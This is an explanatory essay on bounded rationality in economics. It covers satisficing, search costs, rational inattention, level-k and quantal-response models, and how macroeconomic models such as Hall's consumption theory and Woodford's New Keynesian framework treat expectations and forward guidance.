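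Economists also find that loss aversion varies from person to person but do not yet understand why, according to Markus' Academy. In their talk, Thaler and Imas left open whether λ belongs in the utility function or results from limited attention and memory. If λ results from these limits, it may change with the difficulty of the decision, so an economist who has measured it with small bets in a laboratory can't assume it will be the same when people choose a pension.

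## Models of costly attention, search and limited strategic reasoning

Economic theorists modelled limits on information and calculation long before anyone estimated a coefficient of loss aversion. Rogers relied on this history when he cited research on search and incomplete information in his reply to Haldar. But these models differ greatly in how much reasoning they require of people. In some, agents think less than an Econ does, while in others they know less and must think harder to make up for it.

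### The first option that is good enough

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), set out to replace "economic man" with someone who has only the information and computing power that people really have. In one of his examples, a man selling his house considers any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory, which makes $15,000 his *aspiration level*. He looks at offers in the order they arrive and takes the first that reaches this level. His aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't. Simon soon named this way of choosing *satisficing*.

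Simon considered the objection that anybody would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. He replied that a seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before he sees the next, so he can't compare the two. Looking for a good option instead of the best one also takes far less work. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves in chess, eight by each side, for a player to examine. When Simon looked only for a clearly winning line in two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

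Simon's satisficer doesn't need complete preferences, and can therefore do without even the first layer of rationality. Someone looking for a job, for example, can insist on at least $60,000 a year and a commute of less than an hour without deciding how many dollars an extra hour of travel is worth.

The usual name for this approach, *bounded rationality*, does not appear in the 1955 paper. According to Competition Policy International, Simon first used it in 1957. Economists who say that their profession has always recognised the limits of reason can fairly cite him, but he did not think his colleagues had welcomed the idea. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had placed the study of how people actually decide outside economics, and blamed this attitude for the subject's slow progress.

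### Searching until it stops paying

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, treated ignorance in a way most economists found easier to accept. Suppose half the sellers of a good charge $2 and the other half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. If she asks two and buys from the cheaper one, she pays $2.25 on average, and if she asks three, $2.125. The second enquiry saves her 25 cents and the third only 12.5 cents, so if each enquiry takes 20 cents' worth of her time, she should ask two sellers and stop. In general, she should keep searching as long as she expects the next enquiry to save her more than it costs.

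Stigler found that Chicago dealers in 1959 quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same Chevrolet model, with a standard deviation of $42. If such prices follow a bell curve, visiting a second dealer saves a buyer about $24 on average, a third about $12 and a fourth about $8. A buyer who loses $10 worth of time on each visit should therefore see three dealers. She will often pay more than the lowest price in town, so overpaying is not by itself evidence of irrationality. Tourists will tend to pay more than residents, who remember earlier prices, even if both search optimally.

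Simon had already worked out how a fully informed owner would set the lowest price he will accept. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the owner must sell by Friday. If he waits until Friday, he will get $15,000 on average, so on Thursday he should accept anything above $15,000. If he waits until Thursday, he will get $16,250 on average, so on Wednesday he should accept anything above $16,250. By the same reasoning, his lowest price on Tuesday should be about $16,950.

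Like the satisficer, this owner takes the first offer that meets his threshold. But to calculate that threshold, he needs almost complete information about the offers he could receive on every later day. Simon's satisficer starts with a high price and adjusts it as he sees what people offer, without calculating any probabilities.

Stigler saw the same difficulty. He admitted that a buyer new to a market doesn't know how much prices vary, and so doesn't know how much to search, but he left this problem to others. *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, a later paper on search, acknowledges in a footnote that its agents are "assumed to know a great deal", but doesn't discuss how they learned it. Search theory therefore only partly answers Haldar's charge of unlimited information, because Stigler's buyer still knows exactly how many sellers are cheap, even though she doesn't know which ones.

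An economist who sees only the offer that the owner accepts may be unable to tell whether the owner optimised or satisficed. The two theories' predictions differ when circumstances change. If the owner learns that he must sell a day earlier, the optimiser lowers his price at once, while the satisficer may lower his only after some disappointing offers. But Thaler and Imas said in a 2025 talk, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, that economists lack good models of satisficing and so don't know how its predictions differ from those of maximisation.

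### Paying for attention

In Stigler's model, finding a price is costly, but the buyer then knows it perfectly. In theories of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, information may be free, but taking it in is costly, so the agent chooses what to learn and how precisely. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of this research, gives the example of an employer who could read everything about a job applicant but has to decide what is worth reading.

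These models usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. The amount of information a person takes in is the expected fall in her entropy. One reason to use this measure is that it is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask if she chose them well.

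Suppose a woman must choose between two insurance plans. One is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the better one. Her initial entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Let q be the probability that she ends up with the better plan. After studying the plans, her remaining entropy is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). If each unit of information costs her κ, her expected payoff minus this cost is

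q − κ[ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

She should keep studying until a little more accuracy costs as much as it is worth. A small increase in q raises her expected payoff by the same amount, and costs her κ[ln q − ln(1 − q)] times that amount. Setting the two equal gives

ln[q/(1 − q)] = 1/κ, so q = e^(1/κ) / [e^(1/κ) + 1].

She picks the better plan about 73 per cent of the time when κ = 1 and about 98 per cent of the time when κ = 0.25. At κ = 1, it makes sense for her to accept some mistakes, which gives her 0.62. To be certain, she would have to spend 0.69 on information, leaving her with 0.31, less than the 0.5 she could expect from a blind guess.

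Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), proved the general result. If option i has the value vᵢ, the agent chooses it with probability

Pᵢ = Aᵢe^(vᵢ/κ) / [A₁e^(v₁/κ) + A₂e^(v₂/κ) + …],

where Aᵢ is the probability that she would choose option i, averaged over everything she thinks might be true. When all the options look alike beforehand, the A terms are equal and cancel out. This leaves the *logit* formula, perhaps the most widely used description of choices among a few alternatives. Economists had usually derived it by adding random errors with a particular statistical distribution to people's valuations, and nobody had a clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution. Matějka and McKay derived the formula from an agent who makes the best use of limited attention.

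When one option looks better beforehand, that first impression biases the choice. Suppose the woman initially thinks that the first plan has a 60 per cent chance of being better, and that κ is still 1. She will choose it 87 per cent of the time when it is better, but also 48 per cent of the time when it is worse. If she gives it an 80 per cent chance, she will choose it without looking. Similarly, if the employer expects little of a group, he may reject its members without reading their applications, so even an excellent applicant cannot correct his impression.

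The theory also solves an old puzzle about the logit formula. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or a red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is just as fast as the red one. In the standard logit model, the chance of each option becomes one third, so she takes the train less often even though the blue bus offers her nothing new. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows that the buses are equally fast has no reason to tell them apart, so she still takes the train half the time.

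A more recent paper, *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (Engh, 2025), gives the agent more to find out. A person choosing insurance must spend attention to learn about both the coverage of each contract and her own risk of a loss. She again chooses according to a weighted version of the logit formula, and every contract has some chance of being picked.

### Guessing what other people will guess

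Strategic decisions require further reasoning, because the best choice depends on how well other people think. Suppose everyone in a room picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the person closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the average can't exceed about 67, so it makes no sense to pick a higher number. If nobody does, two thirds of the average can't exceed about 44, and if everyone realises this, the limit falls to about 30. Repeating this reasoning leaves only 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

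In *level-k* models, people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to choose at random and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Players above level 0 choose sensibly given their beliefs, but each believes that everyone else thinks one step less.

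Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. She ran three other sessions with a target of half the average. In the first round of these seven sessions, nobody chose 0 and 6 per cent chose a number below 10. Nearly half of the choices were close to what a level-1 or level-2 player would pick, and no more than 10 per cent were at level 3 or above. When the target was two thirds of the average, the average choice was about 37, so the best choice was about 25. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps. Choosing 0 is best only for a player who expects everyone else to choose it too.

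Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. With a target of two thirds, the groups' median choices fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Nagel found little sign that players were learning to think further ahead. When she took the previous round's average as the starting point instead of 50, the most common choice remained about two steps below it, so choices fell because the starting point fell. Players who failed to win mostly adjusted in the direction that would have helped them in the round before.

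Equilibrium therefore predicted the first round poorly, though it was a good guide to where play was heading. Level-k describes the first round better, but about half of the choices were not close to either of its two main predictions. It also assumes that reasoning starts from 50. Nagel checked a starting point of 100, which fitted the choices less well.

Economists have applied the same idea to the disclosure of information. Suppose restaurants can choose whether to post their hygiene scores. The restaurant with the best score will post it. Customers will then think less of the others, which gives the second-best restaurant a reason to post its score too. In theory this continues until only the worst restaurant has nothing to gain by posting. But Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that in many experiments people keep some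 of their information private. One explanation researchers have suggested is that these people don't follow the chain of reasoning far enough.

### Equilibrium with mistakes

Level-k players have mistaken beliefs about one another. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, instead kept beliefs accurate and relaxed the assumption that people always choose their best option. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their expected payoff by more. Each player also allows for the others' mistakes. In the most common version, the probability of each choice follows the logit formula, with the expected payoff in place of vᵢ. As the errors shrink towards zero, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

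Suppose Rose and Colin each show one side of a coin. Rose wins $3 if both show heads and $1 if both show tails. If the coins differ, Colin wins $1. In the Nash equilibrium, Rose shows heads exactly half the time, because otherwise Colin could exploit the pattern. Colin shows heads a quarter of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for Rose. Oddly, raising Rose's prize for two heads from $1 to $3 therefore changes Colin's behaviour but not hers.

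Now let both of them make logit errors, with a noise parameter of 1 in place of κ. If r is the probability that Rose shows heads and c the probability that Colin does, then

r = 1 / [1 + e^(1 − 4c)] and c = 1 / [1 + e^(2r − 1)].

Both equations hold when r is about 0.66 and c is about 0.42. Rose now shows heads more often because of the bigger prize, as most people would expect. If the noise parameter falls to 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.26, which are close to the Nash equilibrium.

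Critics worry that a theory that allows for errors can explain anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in any such game, even under strong restrictions on the errors, unless the economist adds further assumptions. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a book chapter defending the theory, adds four assumptions and shows that they restrict behaviour severely, even without the logit formula. For instance, if players are always more likely to choose a better option than a worse one, Rose must show heads more than half the time, and Colin between a quarter and a half of the time. Any other pattern would contradict the theory, except in the limiting cases where errors vanish or choices become completely random. A good fit is informative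 only if the economist fixed such assumptions before looking at the data.

### Whether these agents are rational

If the cost of attention counts as a constraint, a rationally inattentive agent is rational in the usual sense because it makes the best choice available, whereas a satisficer is not necessarily rational in that sense.

| Agent | Does it make the best choice, given its beliefs? | What it knows or believes |
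|---|---|---|
| Optimal searcher | Yes, after counting the cost of search | How much prices vary, but not who charges what |
| Rationally inattentive agent | Yes, after counting the cost of attention | A prior belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule |
| Satisficer | Not necessarily | Only whether an option is satisfactory |
| Level-k player | Yes | That other people think one step less |
| Player in a quantal response equilibrium | Not always, but costly errors are rarer | How often the others make each choice |

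An inattentive agent can optimise and still look irrational. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that she may pay attention to different things when the set of options changes, so her choices can violate transitivity. If she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, an experimenter therefore can't conclude that she isn't doing her best. This makes the theory harder to refute, but it can still be tested. For example, if one of three plans turns out to be worse than usual while the other two are the same as before, the ratio between her chances of choosing those two must stay the same, according to Matějka and McKay.

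The economist John Conlisk raised a more basic objection in the 1990s. If thinking takes effort, then so does deciding how much to think, and so does deciding how much thought to give to that decision. A theorist has to stop this regress somewhere, which means assuming that people solve the last problem without effort. That problem may also be the hardest. A woman who knew the value of both insurance plans would only have to see that 1 is more than 0, but to choose her level of attention optimally, she has to solve an equation with logarithms.

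Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that rational inattention is an as-if model and suits decisions people make repeatedly. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day has learned which lines to look at, perhaps by trial and error, and doesn't have to work it out again for each applicant. They concede that the model fits badly when the decision is new and urgent, such as when the car in front spins out of control. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover decisions people make only once or twice, such as choosing a pension.

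Satisficing avoids the regress because a satisficer doesn't optimise at any level. But Simon didn't fully explain what sets the aspiration level. He called the idea that it rises and falls with experience a "vague principle", and without a more exact one, an economist can't predict which offer the owner will accept.

### Fast rules

Gerd Gigerenzer, who with Nathan Berg criticised behavioural economists for relying on as-if models, has developed Simon's idea in a different direction. He studies *heuristics*, simple rules for what to look at, when to stop looking and how to decide. To guess which of two cities is larger, someone using a rule called take-the-best might first ask whether either is the national capital. If one is, she picks it and stops. If not, she moves to the next most reliable clue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top football league. In 1996 Gigerenzer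 and Daniel Goldstein reported that in computer simulations with German cities this rule did about as well as statistical methods that weighed all the clues together.

Kahneman and Tversky also studied heuristics, but mostly as a source of errors. Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can be an advantage as well as save effort. A rule with few adjustable parts is less likely to fit accidents in past data instead of lasting patterns. The best-fitting version of prospect theory had this problem when it was used to predict new choices. His argument is strongest under uncertainty and when data are scarce. It is weaker for problems like the takeover game, where ignoring what the seller's acceptance reveals costs the buyer money.

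Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied fast decisions in professional chess, using more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games. Nobody can calculate the perfect move in most positions, so the researchers compared the players with a chess program of roughly human strength and used a much stronger program to judge both sets of moves. When players moved quickly, they departed from the weaker program's choice more often but played better. They also departed from it more often in complicated positions, but their moves were not systematically worse. When they were short of time, they departed from it more often and played worse.

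These results support the view that experts' intuition can be better than limited calculation. They don't prove that thinking less improves a move, because players may move quickly when they already recognise a strong reply. The players had also spent years getting rapid feedback on their decisions, so the results may not apply to people with less practice.

### Noise in the mind and the difficulty of choices

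A newer group of theories explains biases as sensible responses to noise in people's perceptions. Markus' Academy describes this as the second of two strands in behavioural economics. Researchers in the first strand directly change the preferences or beliefs in their models, for example by adding loss aversion. In the second, they assume that people know their perceptions are imprecise and allow for it.

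Suppose a baker sells 100 loaves on an average day and has only a rough impression of how many customers will come today. She should not trust this impression completely. If demand is usually close to 100, an impression of 150 is probably too high, so she should bake some number in between. In the simplest model of rational inattention, her cost is the square of her error, and on average she closes a share

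ξ = 1 − κ/(2σ²)

of the gap between normal and actual demand, where σ is the standard deviation of demand. If the formula gives a negative number, she pays no attention at all. Suppose that costs are in cents and κ is 200. If σ is 20 loaves, ξ is 0.75, so when demand rises to 140 she bakes 130 on average. If σ is only 10, ξ is zero, and she bakes 100 loaves every day. An observer might call her stubborn, but she is using her attention as well as she can.

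The baker chooses how precise her impression will be. In other models of cognitive noise, the imprecision is a fixed feature of how the mind represents quantities. In both kinds of model, people with ordinary preferences react too little to what they see. In a handbook chapter on inattention, Gabaix uses the same idea to write a behavioural version of basic microeconomics, including consumer theory.

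Thaler and Imas pointed out that people's choices often look less noisy as decisions become harder, when they ought to look noisier. Once a problem is complicated enough, people fall back on a simple rule. For example, workers choosing among five pension funds may end up spread across all five, while nearly all of those choosing among two hundred may take the default. Rational inattention can accommodate this if the default looked best to the workers from the start, but the economist then needs evidence of what they thought beforehand.

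To test such theories, researchers also need a measure of difficulty, and Thaler and Imas said that they don't yet have a good one. Computer scientists can measure how much work a problem requires of a machine, but people may find different problems hard. The usual formula for the cost of attention, which is based on entropy, has the same weakness. In experiments that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, but the formula treats the two tasks as equally difficult because each takes a single yes-or-no answer.

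## What macroeconomic models assume about households and firms

Economists have many models of people who reason badly or pay little attention, but critics can fairly ask whether anyone relies on such models for important decisions. Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, is a good field in which to check, because central banks use macroeconomic models when they set interest rates, and the assumption that people are rational has been more firmly established in macroeconomics than in most of economics.

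In October 2026 Robert Hall of Stanford and Michael Woodford of Columbia won the Nobel prize in economics "for microeconomic foundations of macroeconomic stabilisation". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026*, older models relied on statistical links between totals such as inflation and consumption, and seemed to stop working during the oil crises of the 1970s. Hall and Woodford instead built their models from the decisions of households and firms, which the Academy calls "forward looking". The models that made Hall and Woodford famous go further and assume rational expectations.

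Economists had a practical reason for this. Suppose that in the past most increases in income were permanent, and households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. A government that relied on this figure would expect a one-off rebate of $1,000 to raise spending by $900. But households may spend very little of it if they understand that it won't be repeated. Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that most of the statistical relationships in existing models were unreliable in this way, because a new policy changes what people expect. He wanted economists to base their models on things that policy doesn't change, such as preferences.

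Rational expectations were then new to macroeconomics. Cherrier (2026), in *On the microeconomic foundations of macro stabilisation*, a historian's account of the prize, notes that earlier macroeconomists had assumed that people make systematic mistakes when they forecast inflation. Macroeconomists adopted a more demanding kind of rationality in the same decade in which Kahneman and Tversky published their main findings. This is almost the reverse of the popular story, in which economists believed in perfect rationality until psychologists corrected them. Cherrier adds that many younger economists adopted the new mathematics but not the accompanying conclusion that governments can't steady the economy. They preferred to test how people actually spend, save and set prices.

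### Why a planner's spending is unpredictable

Hall (1978), in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis*, asked how consumption would change over time if households planned their spending as well as possible. Suppose a woman can save or borrow at an interest rate r after inflation, and her discount factor δ exactly offsets it, so that δ(1 + r) = 1. If she spends a dollar less this year, she loses u′(c₀), the value to her of an extra dollar of spending this year. Next year she can spend 1 + r dollars more, which is worth δ(1 + r)E[u′(c₁)] to her now, or simply E[u′(c₁)]. Here E stands for the average she expects, given everything she knows. If the loss and the gain were different, she could do better by moving some spending from one year to the other. Her best plan therefore satisfies

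u′(c₀) = E[u′(c₁)].

Now assume that an extra dollar loses value at a steady rate as she spends more, so that u′(c) = a − bc. Then a − bc₀ = a − bE[c₁], and so

E[c₁] = c₀.

A household's best forecast of its spending next year is its spending this year, and it changes its spending only in response to news. Economists call spending that follows this pattern a random walk.

Suppose a worker's employer tells her in January that her pay will go up in July. She starts to spend more in January, so her spending doesn't jump in July when her income does. An economist who knew about the pay rise couldn't have used it to predict a change in her spending in July. If she unexpectedly loses her job in August, she cuts her spending at once.

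The consumer in this theory uses everything useful that she knows. Hall (1987) explains in *Consumption* that if economists found a fact that consumers knew at the time and that helped to predict their later spending, they would have shown that consumers had failed to optimise. A large part of the theory's appeal is that it is easy to test, because economists don't need to know what anyone expected.

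The theory also implies that people spend very little of a windfall. Suppose the woman wins $1,000, the interest rate is 3 per cent, and she plans so far ahead that she might as well live for ever. If she spends an extra x every year,

x(1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + …) = 1,000,

which gives x = 1,000 × 0.03/1.03, or about $29. After she has spent the first $29, the other $971 grows back to $1,000 by the following year. If she had won a permanent pay rise of $1,000 a year instead, she could have spent an extra $1,000 every year. Xinhua's *What pay raises, ice cream prices reveal about 2026 Nobel Prize* (2026) uses the same contrast to explain Hall's work to newspaper readers.

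### Households that spend what they get

Hall found that past income did not help to predict changes in American consumption after the Second World War, which supported the theory, but that share prices did. The share-price result may be due to how spending is measured, even though it seems to conflict with the theory that a planner whose shares go up should spend more immediately. Official figures give average spending over a quarter. If share prices jump in mid-March and everybody reacts the same day, average spending rises a little in the first quarter and much more in the second. Campbell and Mankiw (1989), in *Consumption, Income, and Interest Rates*, report that almost all the predictive power in Hall's test came from the latest quarter's share prices. The predictive power disappeared when they used only older prices.

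Income was the bigger problem for the theory. In *A Reappraisal of Recent Tests of the Permanent Income Hypothesis*, Nelson reanalysed Hall's data using percentage changes instead of dollar changes, and found that past changes in income did help to predict consumption. Other economists argued for years over trends and seasonal patterns in the figures, and some of the rejections of the theory did not hold up. By 1987 Hall judged that consumption was fairly close to a random walk, but that formal tests rejected the theory.

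Campbell and Mankiw (the textbook author) wanted to know how wrong the theory was, since a strict test can reject a theory that is roughly true. They supposed that a share s of all income goes to households that follow the "rule of thumb" of spending whatever they receive, and the rest to planners. The change in total consumption is then

ΔC = sΔY + (1 − s)ε,

where ΔY is the change in total income and ε is the effect of news on planners. If s is 0, this is Hall's theory, so Campbell and Mankiw were using the kind of extension that Rabin would recommend more than twenty years later.

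Campbell and Mankiw couldn't measure s by comparing consumption with income, because good news raises both even if everyone is a planner. They therefore looked only at changes in income that an economist could have predicted from figures at least two quarters old. Planners should not change their spending in response to these. In American data from 1953 to 1986, estimates of s ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, depending on the figures used for the prediction, and centred on about a half. They also found signs of planning. When consumption was high relative to income, income usually grew quickly afterwards, so at least some people had seen the growth coming.

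In 1982, Hall and Frederic Mishkin had used records of individual families' food spending to reach a lower estimate, that about 20 per cent of consumption followed current income. The American Economic Association's *Congratulations to Robert E. Hall and Michael Woodford* (2026) says that later work confirmed Hall's theory for most households. This is a fair summary of Hall and Mishkin's result, but it somewhat overstates the support that Campbell and Mankiw found for the theory.

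The difference greatly affects how much a government payment raises spending. If every household is a planner, a one-off payment of $1,000 raises spending by $29 in the first year. If rule-of-thumb households receive 20 per cent of all income, and the same share of the payment, spending rises by 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 29, or about $223. If they receive half, it rises by about $515.

### Poor, impatient or irrational?

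A household that spends everything it gets can still be rational. A medical student who expects a high salary in ten years would like to spend some of it now, and if no bank will lend to her, her best plan is to spend all she has. Many economists in the 1980s gave this explanation, and according to Hall's survey, most of those who studied borrowing limits thought the limits explained at least part of the evidence. Using a Japanese survey, for example, Fumio Hayashi estimated that 15 per cent of households faced such limits, after allowing for purchases that last. A family that buys a fridge this year doesn't need another next year, so its spending can be erratic even if it benefits steadily from what it owns.

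More recent evidence is harder to explain by borrowing limits alone. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021), in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets*, used tax records to follow Norwegian lottery winners. Winners with little money in the bank spent all of a small prize, about $1,500, within the year. Even winners with plenty of savings spent a little under half of a large prize. Some may have bought cars or furniture, which last for years, but a planner with savings should still have consumed only a small part of the prize in the first year.

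Boehm, Fize and Jaravel tested the theory more directly in an experiment in France, described in *Five Facts about MPCs* (2025). They gave households prepaid cards worth €300. Households with an ordinary card raised their spending by 23 per cent of this sum in the first month. Those whose card expired after three weeks raised their spending by 61 per cent of it. For most households the expiry date should hardly matter, because they can buy their usual groceries with the card and leave their own money in the bank. They seem to have thought of the money on the card as different from the money in their account, which the standard model doesn't allow.

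About a third of American households have hardly any money they can get at quickly, according to *The Wealthy Hand to Mouth* (2014) by Kaplan, Violante and Weidner, but most of these households own a house or a pension. Laibson's present-biased consumers would hold their wealth this way to stop themselves from spending it. Rational consumers would do the same if houses and pensions earned enough more than bank accounts to make up for the inconvenience, so an economist can't tell from balance sheets alone which kind of consumer a household is.

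Defenders of the planning model can also point out that such mistakes often cost little. In 1989 John Cochrane calculated that a consumer whose income moved in line with the national average would lose about a dollar a quarter or less by following current income instead of planning. Losses this small make it unsurprising when people don't plan, but they don't make the model's predictions accurate. A mistake that costs each household a dollar can still make a government's estimate of a rebate's effect wrong by hundreds of dollars per household.

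### Woodford's model

Woodford's 2003 book, *Interest and Prices*, sets out a *New Keynesian* model of the whole economy, in which households plan their spending, firms set prices that they can't change all the time, and a central bank sets the interest rate. The Clark Center Forum's *Keeping Things Steady* (2026) calls the book the bible of modern central banking. In an example that Xinhua reports from the Nobel announcement, an ice cream seller who has printed a menu for the summer has to think in advance about costs and competitors. If fewer customers come than he expected, he sells less ice cream instead of cutting his price. Because prices adjust slowly, a fall in spending can cause a recession, and a central bank can do something about it.

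In its simplest form, the household side of the model is a single equation:

xₜ = E[xₜ₊₁] − σ(rₜ − r*).

Here xₜ is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output in quarter t exceeds its normal level, rₜ is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and r* is the value of rₜ that would keep output normal. σ measures how readily households postpone spending when interest rates are high. If rₜ equals r*, people in the model expect next quarter's gap to be the same as this quarter's, which is Hall's result applied to the whole economy.

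The evidence for this equation was never strong. Campbell and Mankiw found no visible connection between predictable changes in interest rates and predictable changes in consumption, which implies that σ is close to zero even for planners. They described the research that followed Hall as modelling "a single, fully rational, and forward-looking representative consumer". If two leading macroeconomists describe the research this way, critics who say macroeconomists assume perfectly rational people are hardly exaggerating.

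### A promise about the distant future

By the end of 2008 central banks had cut interest rates almost to zero and began making promises about future rates instead, a practice called *forward guidance*. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economists win Nobel for work on managing economic shocks* that Woodford regards the crisis as a key test of his research because his framework explained how such promises could help. People who expect low interest rates later have a reason to spend more now.

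The model makes these promises far too powerful. Suppose the central bank promises to reduce the real interest rate by one percentage point for a single quarter, five years from now, and to keep it at r* in every other quarter. The equation gives an output gap of σ in quarter 20. In quarter 19 the interest rate is r*, but people expect a gap of σ in the next quarter, so the gap is already σ. The same is true in every earlier quarter back to today. The promise therefore raises output today by exactly as much as an immediate cut would, and would do so even if the cut were fifty years away.

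Inflation reacts even more strangely. Firms that set prices today care about demand for as long as those prices may last, so inflation in the model depends on the current output gap, plus about 0.99 times the gap in the next quarter, plus 0.99² times the one after that, and so on. An immediate cut raises the gap for one quarter only. The distant cut raises it for 21 quarters, and

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰

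is about 19. A promise about one quarter in five years' time should therefore raise inflation today 19 times as much as the same cut made at once. Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson named this problem in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle* (2012), after finding that models of this type greatly exaggerated the effects of the Federal Reserve's announcements.

Much of the effect comes from what people believe about one another. A household that responds to the promise has to expect that other households will respond too, raising its income, and that they expect the same of others. This resembles the guessing game in which the only equilibrium is zero and almost nobody chooses it.

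### Gabaix's repair

Xavier Gabaix, whose work on inattention includes a behavioural version of consumer theory, made one change to the equation in *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (2020):

xₜ = M × E[xₜ₊₁] − σ(rₜ − r*).

If M is 1, this is Woodford's model. If M is less than 1, people think about the future in the right way but don't fully take it in, so their forecasts stay too close to normal. Gabaix used 0.85. If a rational forecaster expects output to be 10 per cent above normal next quarter, Gabaix's household expects 8.5 per cent. If the same boom is four quarters away, the household expects 5.2 per cent, because the 10 per cent is multiplied by 0.85 once for each quarter.

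The promise of a cut for a single quarter five years away now raises output today by 0.85²⁰ × σ, about 4 per cent of its effect in Woodford's model. Gabaix gives firms a similar factor of about 0.8. With both factors, the promise raises inflation today by a little under half as much as an immediate cut, instead of 19 times as much.

Gabaix uses the same numbers to describe the bias for every kind of policy, so he can't apply it only where he needs it. Those numbers also have other consequences that economists can check. A perfectly rational household that gets a tax cut now has no reason to spend more if it knows it will have to pay higher taxes later to cover the cut. The household in Gabaix's model partly overlooks the later taxes, so it spends some of the money, as many real households do.

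The failure of Woodford's model doesn't prove that people are irrational. *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited* (McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2016) keeps rational expectations but assumes that households can't insure themselves against losing income and can borrow only a limited amount. Such households are reluctant to run down their savings because of something that may happen in five years, so the promise has much less effect. But Iván Werning showed that if recessions make people's incomes riskier, uninsured households can react to distant promises even more strongly than households in the standard model.

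Differences between households have become a major subject in macroeconomics. In 2026 the American Economic Association gave its Clark Medal to Ludwig Straub, and *Ludwig Straub, Clark Medalist 2026* praises his work on bringing these differences into macroeconomic models. In many of these models, rich and poor households react differently to the same policy, though every household may still forecast perfectly well. A newspaper reader could easily mistake this for behavioural economics. Straub has also combined the two approaches. In *Micro Jumps, Macro Humps* (2020), he, Adrien Auclert and Matthew Rognlie assumed that households notice changes in their own income immediately but are slow to learn about the economy as a whole.

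### Checking people's forecasts

Economists can also test rational expectations by collecting people's forecasts and checking whether anything they knew at the time helps to predict their errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared the errors of professional forecasters with the latest changes in their forecasts:

actual inflation − average forecast = b × (average forecast − previous average forecast).

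The coefficient b measures how far inflation tends to exceed the average forecast for each percentage point by which forecasters have raised it. If they all have the same information and use it properly, b should be zero. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated it at about 1.2 for American inflation over the coming year. At that value, if forecasters raise their average forecast from 2 to 3 per cent, inflation tends to come out at 4.2 per cent, so they have raised their forecast less than half as much as they should have.

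This refutes the assumption that everyone is both rational and fully informed, but each forecaster may still be rational. If every forecaster has a different and unreliable impression of the economy, each should respond to it cautiously, like the baker who doesn't fully trust her impression of how many customers will come. Averaging the forecasts cancels out their separate errors but not their shared caution, so the average moves too slowly.

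If this explanation were complete, a forecaster's own revisions wouldn't predict her own errors. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020) found that for most of the economic series they examined, individual forecasters who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far. The average forecast reacts too little to news, even though individual forecasters react too much. Rational forecasters could produce the first pattern, but not the second.

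Ordinary households forecast less accurately than these professionals. For most of the 2010s, the typical respondent in the University of Michigan's survey expected American prices to rise by about 3 per cent over the following year, but prices rose by less than 2 per cent a year on average. Muth's theory is inconsistent with millions of people being wrong in the same direction for that long. Defenders can reply that people who set prices and wages may know more than the average respondent, or that households don't act on the numbers they give to interviewers. Both are possible, but economists who make this reply need evidence of what people do act on.

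### Woodford's second thoughts

Woodford himself has looked for alternatives to rational expectations. In *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite* (2019), he compared people to a chess program that looks several moves ahead and then uses a rough score to evaluate the positions it reaches. The households in his model plan carefully for a limited number of quarters. They decide how much wealth to leave at the end of that period by estimating its value from past experience.

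If a household plans eight quarters ahead, a promise about interest rates in five years has no effect on its plans until three years have passed. When Woodford let horizons differ across households in a particular way, he got an equation for total spending very similar to Gabaix's, in which expected future output is multiplied by a number below 1. But Woodford's households calculate correctly within their horizons and learn only slowly about what lies beyond them. If a central bank permanently changes its policy, Gabaix's households keep underestimating the change's future effects, while Woodford's gradually come to understand them.

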